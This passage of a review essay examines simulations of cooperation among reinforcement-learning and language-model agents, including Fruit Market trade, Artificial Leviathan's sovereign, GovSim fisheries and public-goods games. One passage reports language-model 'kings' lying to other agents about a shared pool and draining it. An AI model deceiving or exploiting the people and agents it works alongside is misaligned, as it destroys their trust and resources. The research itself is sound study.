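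The designers also wrote the terms of the Harvest contract. They identified taking apples from sparse areas as the problem, so the agents only have to agree on the size of the penalty. In a similar orchard that Willis and colleagues tested in 2025, the apples recovered only after the researchers made the agents share reward. A contract lets the agents decide whether to share, but someone still has to work out what the sharing should achieve.

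### Barter and hunger

Trade could give agents a reason not to attack each other even without a general agreement, since a neighbour who grows useful food can keep supplying it only while alive. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) studied whether agents would discover trade from scratch. Economists usually assume that people already know how to exchange goods, but a reinforcement learner has to learn that it can harvest fruit, that another agent has a fruit it would prefer, and that they can swap.

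In the Fruit Market world, apple farmers are good at harvesting apples and banana farmers at harvesting bananas, but each would rather eat the other fruit. A farmer who tries to harvest the other fruit has only a 5% chance of success. There is no money, but agents can offer some number of one fruit for some number of the other. When two agents close to each other make compatible offers, the program carries out the exchange.

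The agents learned to harvest the fruit they were good at harvesting and trade it for the fruit they liked. When the researchers made a fruit more or less plentiful, production and prices mostly moved in the direction economics textbooks predict. On a map with separate regions, each fruit was cheaper where it was common.

Some agents then became merchants. In one version, walls divided the map so that only agents in a central region could trade with both sides. When the researchers cut the number of trees in that region to a quarter, about half of the eight agents there began buying fruit on the cheap side and selling it on the expensive side. With a tenth of the trees, six did. None did when at least half of the trees remained. The researchers did not reward agents for being merchants, and the opportunity existed only because other agents had already created the price difference.

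Trade also depended on a hunger penalty. In the standard version, an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point of reward per step until it eats. When Johanson and colleagues removed this penalty, the agents hardly traded and the group earned much less, even though the penalty could only take points away.

Their main explanation is that agents soon learn to eat fruit as soon as they get it, which leaves them with nothing to offer. Two agents would have to resist eating, meet and make matching offers by chance before either could learn that trading is worthwhile. The threat of hunger gives agents a reason to carry spare fruit, and once they do, random offers sometimes succeed. In line with this, agents trained without the hunger penalty carried less than one fruit of each kind on average.

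Trade also appeared without the penalty, a little later, when the researchers made it impossible for farmers to harvest the other fruit at all. Agents therefore seem to need either a reason to hold on to food or no other way to get what they want. An older learning algorithm largely failed even in the standard version of Fruit Market.

Hunger encouraged agents to trade because it made them keep stocks of food, and they then discovered trade by accident. The survival pressure was mild, since hungry agents lost reward but did not die.

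Trade in Fruit Market doesn't require trust, because the program completes both sides of the exchange. An agent that hands over an apple receives the agreed bananas, whereas in a state of nature the partner could take the apple and leave. Fruit Market shows that agents can learn to specialise and bargain when exchanges are secure, but it doesn't show that trade would make exchanges secure.

### Meeting strangers

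All of these experiments measured agents with partners they had learned alongside. Köster and colleagues drew eight agents at a time from a population of 12, and Johanson and colleagues drew ten from 16, so an agent's partners varied but always came from its own population. A group that has learned to punish anyone who doesn't plant red may look very cooperative in such a test, yet may not cooperate with a group that has learned to punish anyone who doesn't plant green.

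Melting Pot, a set of test worlds from DeepMind, addresses this gap. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train the unfamiliar agents for these scenarios instead of designing each one by hand.

In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), researchers may train a population however they like in a given world, then test some of its members there with individuals they have never met. Because the trained agents already know the map and the rules, a drop in performance suggests that they have trouble dealing with strangers. A group may do badly if it cooperates only because all its members share the same habits, or if it cooperates with everybody and is easy to exploit.

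Studies that use Melting Pot's games don't always test whether agents cooperate with strangers. Vinitsky and colleagues took both their games from Melting Pot but tested each group only among its own members. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies agents that communicate, leaves out the scenarios with strangers and gives each agent the sum of everyone's rewards. That is a reasonable way to study teamwork, but sharing the rewards removes the social dilemma. A good result on Melting Pot may therefore be no evidence that selfish agents can cooperate with strangers.

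More recent work, such as the 2026 experiments by Weis and colleagues, suggests that training against varied partners can help, but the interactions in those experiments were much simpler than running an orchard or enforcing a taboo.

Learners may also come to treat some agents better than others. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* reports this in a game where eight agents collect red, green and blue resources and then seek each other out. When two agents meet, the program scores how well their collections match by multiplying their amounts of each colour and adding the results. Two agents with 3 red each score 3 × 3 = 9, while an agent with 3 red and one with 3 green score 0. Agents can therefore benefit from sticking with partners who reliably collect the same colour, even if they have no bias against the others.

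## The experiment that reported a Hobbesian sovereign

Unlike the reinforcement learners described so far, a language model already has some grasp of promises, threats and obedience, so researchers can offer it Hobbes's bargain in words. Dai and colleagues did this in *Artificial Leviathan*, which they presented at a 2024 workshop on AI and behavioural science and revised in August 2026. They report that nine language-model agents robbed one another at first, came under a single ruler, and then mostly farmed and traded in peace.

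*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological research on language models, describes the result as a society gradually moving from looting to a stable community under one authority, but does not mention that an agent who submits can never take it back. That rule explains most of why a single ruler appeared, while the fall in robbery depended more on what the agents read in their prompts.

### The rules of the world

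The nine agents run on gpt-3.5-turbo with a memory of 30 events. Each starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food and eats 1 unit of food a day. Every day, an agent first responds to any actions other agents have directed at it, such as an offer to trade, and then farms, robs, trades or donates.

Food is less scarce than this may suggest. In a log that Dai and colleagues print, one day of farming yields about 2.8 units of food. At that rate, an agent that kept its land could feed itself by farming two days out of five.

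Agents differ in aggressiveness, covetousness and strength. The first two are numbers in the prompt, and they matter only if the language model responds to them. Strength also affects an agent's odds when the program randomly picks the winner of a fight.

An agent facing a robber can resist, which starts a fight, or concede. If it concedes, the robber takes what it wants and becomes the victim's *superior*, and the victim becomes its *subordinate*. Dai and colleagues describe this as a contract in which the subordinate gives up its property in return for protection from other robbers. The contract is permanent. If the superior concedes to another agent, all its subordinates join the new superior's group with it.

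### One fight

The program draws each agent's strength from a bell curve with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It then uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to turn the difference in strength into a chance of winning. If *d* is the robber's strength minus the target's, the standard sigmoid gives the robber a chance of

1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Suppose agent A, with a strength of 0.9, tries to rob agent B, with a strength of 0.5. Each is one standard deviation from the average, so this is a fairly uneven match. The difference of 0.4 gives A a 1/(1 + 0.67) chance of winning, or about 60%. If A wins, it takes food or land from B and gains social position. If it loses, it gains nothing and its social position falls.

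B could win four such fights in ten. B will lose three fights in a row to A about 21% of the time, but A will lose three in a row to B about 6% of the time, so luck has a large effect on who submits to whom. The rule also gives the agents the rough equality that Hobbes's argument depends on, since nobody is strong enough to feel safe.

### From robbery to a single ruler

Dai and colleagues set three benchmarks. The agents should start out in conflict, form contracts that lead to a *commonwealth* (the state in which everyone has the same superior), and then behave more peacefully.

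All four runs with the standard settings met these benchmarks. In the run the researchers chart, robbery at first made up more than 60% of actions, and the ninth agent came under the common ruler on day 21. No agent donated anything in any run.

The researchers then changed one setting at a time, usually with three runs for each value. Across all 85 runs, robbery fell from 39.1% of actions before the commonwealth to 3.7% afterwards. Resisted robbery, their measure of violence, fell from 31.2% to 1.0%. Farming and trade both rose.

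Subordinates may not resist their superior, so part of the fall in violence is built into the rules. In the pooled figures, victims resisted about 80% of robberies before the commonwealth (0.312/0.391) and about 27% afterwards (0.010/0.037). If they had kept resisting 80%, violence would still have fallen to about 0.030. By this rough estimate, the ban on resisting can directly explain only about 0.02 of the total fall of 0.302. Nearly all the rest came from agents attempting fewer robberies.

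The software didn't force that change, so something else led the agents to stop robbing. Subordinates could still rob one another, and the sovereign could rob any of them with no risk of a fight. Yet with nine agents, unresisted robberies made up at most about one in four of the sovereign's turns.

These before-and-after comparisons can't show that the sovereign caused the peace, because robbery might have declined anyway as agents gained experience. The "after" figures also include only runs that produced a sovereign.

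### Memory, sampling and population

Memory had the clearest effect on how long the agents took to submit. When they remembered only the previous day, they took more than 90 days on average to accept a single ruler, and Dai and colleagues describe a case in which no commonwealth formed. Before anyone conceded, agents with longer memories robbed less and farmed slightly more. The researchers think that forgetful agents kept repeating aggressive actions because they didn't remember the bad consequences.

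That is plausible, but the prompt also includes an instruction to concede only after losing to the same robber many times. An agent that remembers one day can't know that it has lost many times. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is consistent with this instruction.

In another test, the program erased an agent's memory whenever it became a subordinate or a superior. Behaviour changed more sharply after concession, and accepted trades rose 1.54 times as much as in the standard runs. This is hard to reconcile with a Hobbesian explanation, in which people obey because they know what life without a ruler is like. These agents had no memory of the fighting, and only the prompt indicated their new position.

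The Top P setting controls how far the language model can stray from its most likely answer. At a Top P of 0.5, the program keeps only the most likely words, stopping once they make up half of the probability. If the model gives "resist" a probability of 80% and "concede" 20%, it will always resist, whereas without the limit it would concede one time in five.

At 0.5, agents only robbed and resisted robbery, and no common ruler appeared. Dai and colleagues first treated this setting as a measure of intelligence and suggested that farming and trade appealed less to rational agents. In the revision, they call it "behavioral predictability", which is a better name because restricting a model to its most likely words doesn't make it reason better. They also said the runs may have been too short for a ruler to appear.

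The result suggests that agents may have submitted partly because the model occasionally gave its less likely answer. An agent that concedes once remains a subordinate, even if the model would have chosen to resist on the next 20 occasions. At the other extreme, very random settings produced nonsense, such as agents choosing to "party" or to inherit land from their former selves.

Groups of 5 and 15 agents behaved much like groups of 9. The researchers found no strong relationship between population size and how often agents farmed, traded or robbed.

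### Why permanent submission leads to one ruler

Here, a head is an agent with no superior. At the start all nine agents are heads, each of a group containing only itself. Whenever one head concedes to another, their groups merge and the number of heads falls by one. No rule lets a group split, so the number never rises. After eight concessions one head remains, and no agent outside its group is left to challenge it.

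Suppose agent 3 has two subordinates, 1 and 7, and agent 5 has one, agent 2. Agent 5 robs agent 3, which concedes. Agents 1, 3 and 7 now belong to agent 5, although 1 and 7 took no part in the decision. One more concession could put all five agents under the head of another group.

A single sovereign is therefore the only possible final state as long as heads keep robbing one another and sometimes concede. If the chance of another concession never falls below some minimum above zero, the probability that two or more heads remain approaches zero over time. Agents can delay this by conceding less often, or prevent it by never conceding, as they did at a Top P of 0.5. They can't settle into two stable groups, a loose alliance or a council of equals.

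Agents choosing at random would end up in the same place. Suppose each head robs another head on 40% of days and the victim concedes 20% of the time, which are roughly the pooled rates of robbery and non-resistance before the commonwealth. Each head then gains a concession on about 8% of days. With nine heads, the first merger takes about 1/(9 × 0.08) = 1.4 days, and the last one, between two heads, takes about 6. Adding up all eight waits gives

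(1/0.08) × (1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2) ≈ 23 days,

close to the 21 days in the charted run. If victims conceded only 5% of the time, the wait would be about 91 days, similar to the average for agents with one day of memory.

This calculation uses rates from the experiment, and superiors probably committed some of the unresisted robberies against subordinates who had no choice. It doesn't show that gpt-3.5-turbo was choosing at random. But these rules would produce a single ruler after about three weeks even if no agent understood what a sovereign was for, so the four matching runs are weak evidence that any agent did.

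The rules also affect what the agents can be said to have agreed to. Each of the eight subordinates conceded once, to whoever was robbing it at the time. Possibly only one of them conceded to the eventual sovereign, because the rest could have come under its rule when their superior did. The simulation resembles what Hobbes called a commonwealth by acquisition, in which people submit to a conqueror out of fear, more than it resembles a founding agreement among equals. But in Hobbes's account the conquered accept the ruler they will obey, and most of these agents may not have done so.

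Agents in Artificial Leviathan have no way to become less subordinate, whereas actors in Axelrod's tribute model could lose commitment to one another by fighting on opposite sides.

### What the prompts supply

Hobbes named competition, distrust and glory as the causes of quarrel, and Dai and colleagues included all three in their prompt. They described covetousness as wanting food and land beyond one's needs, and told each agent that it knows little about others and is suspicious of them. They also wrote that "glory is more important than self-preservation" and that an agent would rather die than suffer slander.

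The prompt then goes beyond motives and recommends actions. According to the prompt, an agent with less than 1 unit of food must rob to survive, although the program would let it farm. Farming brings no social position, while successful robbery often brings more food and higher standing. Agents also read that they are under no ethical restraint. High early rates of robbery are therefore poor evidence that language models turn to violence without a government.

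An agent facing a robber gets a separate prompt. It instructs the agent to weigh its desire for glory and its chance of winning against conceding, and to pick whichever has the higher utility. It also says that an agent wouldn't want to concede to someone it has never lost to, and that conceding is correct only after many losses. The prompt therefore describes Hobbes's transition in advance, in which agents resist at first and submit after enough defeats.

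The advice about losing streaks doesn't fit the simulated world well either. According to the prompt, an agent that has lost repeatedly is unlikely to win. But most fights are nearly even, and a few losses are weak evidence of the opponent's strength. With the standard sigmoid, an agent of average strength that had lost three times in a row to the same opponent should still put its chance of winning the next fight at about 49%. An agent that submitted at that point would be following the prompt more than responding to its own weakness.

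The prompt's wording changes again after an agent concedes. Before conceding, the agent reads that others may take its food and give nothing back, so it shouldn't trust those it doesn't know. Afterward, as a subordinate, it reads that it is familiar with everyone in its group, that its superior protects its land, and that the superior will punish cheats. It may now deal only with members of that group. Once everyone belongs to one group, the prompt describes all possible partners as familiar. One would expect this change of text to increase trade, whatever the agent had experienced.

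Subordinates may get little protection. The prompt encourages superiors to protect them and punish offenders, but punishment isn't one of the four actions, so a superior can presumably retaliate only by robbing the offender. The superior's protection is mostly just described in the prompt, whereas the subordinate's obedience is a built-in rule. Similarly, agents are told that trading partners may cheat, but a partner can only accept or reject an offer, and the program appears to complete every accepted trade.

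The sovereign's prompt also specifies that robbing subordinates brings no extra fame. Because the sovereign is instructed to value glory above its own life, this removes its main reason to rob. That may explain why sovereigns robbed so little when they could do so without risk.

### The case for the result

Dai and colleagues' main defence is that the result held under many settings. They varied aggressiveness, covetousness, strength, memory and population size, and drew the agents' traits from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve. They report that the three benchmarks held throughout, apart from the difficulties with very short memory. Most of the settings had correlations below 0.1 with the behaviour they measured.

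The low correlations could also arise because the language model responds little to individual words or numbers in its prompt, a possibility the researchers themselves raise. If changing aggressiveness from 0.2 to 0.6 barely affects what the model writes, getting the same outcome at both values doesn't test much. None of these variations removed permanent submission or the inheritance of subordinates, the rules that make a single ruler the final state.

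A better argument in their favour is that agents had to choose to concede, and did not always do so. The agents also seem to have responded to what happened to them. Robbers waited longer to rob again after a target resisted than after one gave in, and the difference was statistically significant. This fits learning from memory, but the prompt explicitly tells agents to rob more if robbery has worked, and a robber whose victim concedes can rob that victim again without a fight.

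In the revised paper, Dai and colleagues call the outcome only "structurally Hobbesian". That description is reasonable if it means that conflict, submission and relative peace occur in the order Hobbes gave. It leaves open whether the agents submitted for Hobbes's reasons.

Giving agents Hobbesian motives to see where they lead is also legitimate by the standards of *The PIMMUR Principles*. The motives alone don't determine the outcome, because suspicious agents who seek glory could have fought endlessly or formed several rival groups. Telling the agents when to concede comes much closer to determining it, and making every concession permanent determines most of the rest.

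### Controls that would separate the causes

The easiest first test would be to replace the language model with random choices at the same rates of robbery and concession. If the random agents also reach one sovereign in about the same time, only the differences between the two sets of runs would need a psychological explanation.

The next change would be to make submission revocable. Each day, a subordinate could refuse a demand or leave the group, at the risk of a fight. Full unity would then be hard to maintain, because even if each of eight subordinates had just a 1% chance of leaving on a given day, someone would leave about every 13 days. Researchers should therefore record the size of the largest group and how long it lasts, instead of waiting for all nine agents to have the same superior. If subordinates mostly stayed with rulers who protected them and left those who robbed them,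 that would be much better evidence of a social contract than any of the current runs provide.

Some researchers have begun to study leaders whom the agents elect. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) examines them in groups of language models that have to manage a shared resource. Electing a leader is a different problem from submitting to a robber, but it makes authority depend on the agents' choice.

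Ending the inheritance of subordinates would test whether each agent accepts the final ruler. If two heads remained and one with four subordinates conceded, those four would become free to submit, resist or form a group of their own, and the number of heads would rise to five instead of falling to one. A single sovereign could appear only if all eight other agents conceded to it personally, which would seldom happen among the random agents.

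A neutral prompt would keep the facts about food, land, fights and the available actions, but drop the advice about when to rob or concede. It should also drop the current prompt's Hobbesian terms, "commonwealth" and "violent death", which may lead a model to recall *Leviathan* and continue its story. A second version could reverse the advice, for example by telling agents to concede early or to value food above glory.

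*The PIMMUR Principles* used this three-way comparison on the fake-news simulation, also with a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. When agents were instructed to show confirmation bias, 56% ended up believing the false story, compared with 33% without the instruction. An effect that size would matter in the Hobbesian experiment too. If a neutral prompt reduced early robbery from 39% of actions to 10%, the agents would hardly be starting in a state of nature.

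Ideally, researchers would make these changes separately and then together. If agents with a neutral prompt still fought at first and then mostly stayed under one ruler they were free to leave, Dai and colleagues' interpretation would look much stronger. If groups formed but kept breaking up, permanence probably caused the original result.

### Newer models under a ruler

No one seems to have published a rerun of Artificial Leviathan with newer language models. The closest test, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), starts with a ruler already in place. It tests whether having a sovereign makes agents better off, but it can't show whether they would create one.

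Four agents share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. At the end of each round, whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. In one version all four are equal, and each may take up to $30 a round. In the others, three agents choose first, and the fourth, a boss or king, sees their choices before taking its share. A boss can take up to $30, while a king can take everything that is left.

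Each agent's payoff for a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Taking another $3 therefore raises an agent's own payoff by 0.25 (a gain of 1 minus a loss of 0.75) and lowers each of the other three agents' payoffs by 0.75. An agent thinking only about the current round will always take more.

A king who thinks ahead has good reason not to take everything. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king takes all of it, it gets 75/3 = 25 and the game ends. If it takes $15, it gets 15/3 + 60/4 = 20, and the pool grows back to $120. Repeating this for 12 rounds earns it 240. Hobbes expected monarchs to see this, since he thought no king could be rich if his subjects were poor.

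Most of the language models didn't. The table shows how many of the 12 rounds the pool lasted, averaged over five runs, for six of the eleven models Borah tested.

| Model | All equal | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

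Five of the six models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds when the agents were equal. Under a king, only GPT-4o did so in every run. GPT-5 did well under a boss but not under a king, so the $30 limit made the difference for that model. In the best runs of GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last round, when there was no future harvest to protect.

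Another version let the king lie to the others about how much was in the pool. GPT-4o then kept the pool going to the end in only 60% of runs, and o3 in 20%. The other four models in the table never did.

These kings behaved very differently from the sovereigns in Artificial Leviathan, who seldom robbed their subordinates. The two simulations differ in too many ways to conclude that newer models make worse rulers. For example, Borah's kings could destroy the common supply in a single turn, and nobody had told them that taking from their subjects would bring no glory.

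## Language-model agents sharing a fishery, a pasture or a river

Most research on language models and shared resources starts with agents of equal standing and no ruler. Much of it uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. As in the apple commons, agents who take too much ruin their own supply. They can't drive rivals away, so they can protect the resource only by taking less themselves or by talking others into taking less.

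### One month at the lake

Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month has four steps.

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all five catches at once and tells everyone what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language. The software doesn't enforce anything they agree on.
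4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts at most 12 months.

In a second scenario, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture, and in a third, factory owners whose factories pollute a river decide how much to produce. All three scenarios use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues tried to write instructions that encouraged neither cooperation nor greed. The agents don't need to eat, so GovSim has no survival pressure in the strict sense.

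### How a small excess empties the lake

Let *h* be the stock at the start of a month and *x* the group's total catch. The fish that remain double to 2(h − x), so the stock doesn't shrink as long as

2(h − x) ≥ h, which simplifies to x ≤ h/2.

From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, which gives each agent 120 tons over 12 months. If the agents instead split the whole lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons and the run ends.

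Suppose one agent takes 11 tons while the others take 10 each. The lake then refills only to 98 tons. To bring it back to 100, the group must catch 48 tons the next month, 2 fewer than the usual 50. If all five share that cut equally, the greedy agent gains 1 ton and gives up 0.4, while the other four lose 1.6 tons between them. This makes the lake a social dilemma, at least when all the agents share the cut.

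The shortage grows quickly if nobody corrects it. The table shows the stock at the start of each month if the group keeps trying to catch the same amount.

| Group's monthly catch | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 51 tons | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38 |
| 55 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
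| 60 tons | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one of five agents takes one extra ton a month, the lake is empty in month 6. Missing fish don't breed, so the previous month's shortage doubles and the new excess catch adds to it. After two months the lake is still 94% full, so an agent that looks at it may think nothing is wrong.

### Results for the models of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. Eight of the 13 models in their main results never kept a resource going for 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs, and its runs lasted 9.3 months on average. Several smaller models used up the resource in the first month, before the agents could talk.

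The researchers then removed the discussion for the four best models, and overuse rose by 22%. When the agents could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the safe amount. More than half of their remarks were negotiation, most of the rest shared information, and about 1% were excuses or punishment.

To test how well such agreements hold, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became much less equal. In one of the better runs, the newcomer fished heavily at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. This looks like a group teaching a norm, but all four were losing fish to the newcomer and would have had reason to object even if they had no norm.

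Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they couldn't work out how the whole group's choices would affect the stock. If 60 tons of fish are left, an agent that considers only how much can safely be caught will arrive at 30 tons. But if all five agents try to catch that much, their total will be 150. The safe share is 6 tons each, which an agent can find only by considering what the other four will do.

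The researchers tested each model on such skills separately, with 150 problems per test. One test asked for the safe amount without telling the model what the others would take. Scores on it accounted for 82% of the differences between models in survival time. When models chose a catch on their own, even the best picked a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. The 82% figure is a correlation across models, though, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so it doesn't show that prediction in particular is the cause.

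### "What if everybody does that?"

Piatti and colleagues tested this more directly by supplying the missing step. Moral philosophers call it *universalization*, which means asking before acting what would happen if everyone did the same. The researchers told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Survival time rose by four months on average.

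But the program calculated the amount and put it in the sentence, so agents with a full lake read that the limit was 10 tons and didn't have to work it out. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared several kinds of moral prompt and concluded that most of the benefit came from the number, since prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses the GovSim resource without any discussion between agents, leaves the sentence out because it gives agents the reasoning the experiment is supposed to test.

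The prompt still helps diagnose why the agents overfish. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence giving the safe limit, and kept it full for all 12 months with it. A model that was simply greedy would have had little reason to change its behaviour after reading the limit.

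### Newer models and different wording

Studies soon contradicted the claim that only the largest models can sustain the fishery. Curvo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, survived all 12 months in every run and caught almost the maximum possible. Silverio and colleagues then got a sustainable result from a much smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

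Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in the same group. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then accepted the limit that the others proposed, and the fish stock survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in only one of three runs. With three or four, it collapsed almost at once. Agents can persuade one another only after the first harvest, and by then too few fish may be left. If one agent takes 20 tons and four take 10 each, the stock recovers only to 80 tons, and 10 tons each is then too much.

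A GovSim score depends on the story as well as on the incentives. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a house where five housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable, with equivalent arithmetic. Nearly all the models succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini and others that had emptied the lake within two months. The housemates also discussed taking turns, which the fishing agents never did, although real fishers at Alanya rotated their spots. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models gave more weight to avoiding a loss, and that they had learned to share chores from their training.

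In a harder version by Faulkner and colleagues, eight agents share the resource for six rounds, and the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3. Groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. The researchers gave leaders personas ranging from altruistic to competitive, while leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, so part of the improvement may come from putting altruists in the group. GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful lasted 5.8 rounds under a fixed leader written to care about the group, compared with 4.5 under elected leaders and 1.9 with no leader. Elections helped mainly by keeping out bad leaders, since agents seldom voted for the competitive candidates.

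### A lake that agents need to live

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added survival pressure. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less must use its savings, and once those run out it permanently leaves the game. Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 with five runs each.

When the lake is healthy, the agents need 35 units a round and can safely take 50, but only 21 of the 40 runs reached round 12 with nobody starving. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but most of its agents starved because they caught too little.

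In another version, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. The software enforced these laws automatically. The success rate rose to 75%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four out of five. After correction for the number of comparisons, the overall improvement could still be due to chance.

Laws did little to prevent starvation when the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round. Only one run in 40 reached the end without starvation. The group needed either savings or fewer members. Agents often proposed laws to expel someone but almost always voted them down. When the ballot named the agent to be expelled, such laws passed 1.6% of the time across all three lake sizes.

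Rehm tested this reluctance by putting a fixed law to separate votes. The law won 8% approval when the ballot named the victim, but 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round, so the ballot named nobody. Two-thirds of voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had understood it. The prompt mattered at least as much. Under the worst scarcity, 34% of agents accepted their own expulsion. Adding a sentence about duty to the community to the prompt raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

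### Whether better reasoning helps

Reasoning mostly helps agents share a fishery. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason did better in GovSim than general models of similar size. In Rehm's shrinking lake, letting agents reason at length before deciding raised success from 1 run in 40 to 11 in 40.

Rehm's measure of success doesn't count expelled agents as starved, however, and all 11 successful runs expelled members. The runs that reached round 12 had about two of their five agents left on average. When Rehm instead gave the group a shared reserve of 100 units, 11 runs also succeeded, and ten of them kept all five agents. The lake fell 7 units short each round, so the reserve could cover the gap for 14 rounds if the agents passed a law to distribute it.

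Public goods games give the opposite result. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents each received 20 tokens per round. Each agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributor gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it gives. The last two columns show how often agents gave 5 tokens or fewer and what they earned per round.

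| Model | Average contribution | Gave 5 or fewer | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last four models, which reason at length before answering, gave less than the first two. Other differences between the models could explain this, but *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found the same effect within one model. In a single-round game, making GPT-4o reason through five or six steps cut its cooperation by about 60%.

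The games differ in what a selfish agent should conclude. In the fishery, an agent that thinks ahead has reason to leave some fish for next month. In a single round of a public goods game, contributing is never in its interest, however carefully it reasons. Leibo and colleagues found a similar split, with larger networks fighting more in one game and cooperating more in the other. The difference between games can't explain everything, because in the repeated game the agents that reasoned also earned less than the two ordinary models. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from the evidence that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, which is probably right.

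### Norms learned from neighbours

GovSim's agents are told exactly how the fish regrow. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld the payoff rules so that agents had to learn from results. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, eats a fixed amount and can punish another at a loss to itself. After seeing how a few others have done, each agent proposes a rule in words, and the group votes on which to adopt. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

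The stock grows fastest when the lake is half full. It then regrows by 5% of the lake's capacity per round in the harsh environment and 15% in the rich one. A half-full lake in GovSim regrows by 50%, so the agents here have much less room for error.

Gupta and colleagues gave each agent an initial belief. An altruistic agent might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Groups were altruistic, selfish or mixed. The researchers ran each combination of model, group and environment ten times.

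In the harsh environment, altruistic groups lasted longer if they ran on larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o). Groups running on smaller models collapsed early whatever beliefs they started with. In the rich environment, groups running on smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because altruists sometimes caught so little that they starved. Mixed groups did best in the rich environment in a simpler simulation with rule-following agents, but not consistently when the agents were language models.

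In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival, compared with 2% for the initial belief. DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, especially when its initial belief was selfish. It adjusted its fishing targets early and cautiously raised them near the end. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on low targets and usually lasted about 30 rounds.

The researchers also switched off parts of the system for three of the models. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average when they could neither vote on a rule nor see how others had done, 18 when they could only see others' results, and 27 when they could only vote. Selfish groups that could only vote lasted longer, at 38 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents who can see others' results copy whoever is doing well at the moment, who may be overfishing.

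There is less evidence about punishment. Cooperation among the rule-following agents collapsed faster after the researchers disabled punishment, but they didn't run that test on the language-model groups, so the experiment can't show whether those groups needed it.

### Seed agents

Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups showed that a cooperative model can persuade a greedier one. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this, which they call a *seed agent*. They had another model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games, kept the examples in which it cooperated and argued well for cooperation, and trained Qwen3-14B on them.

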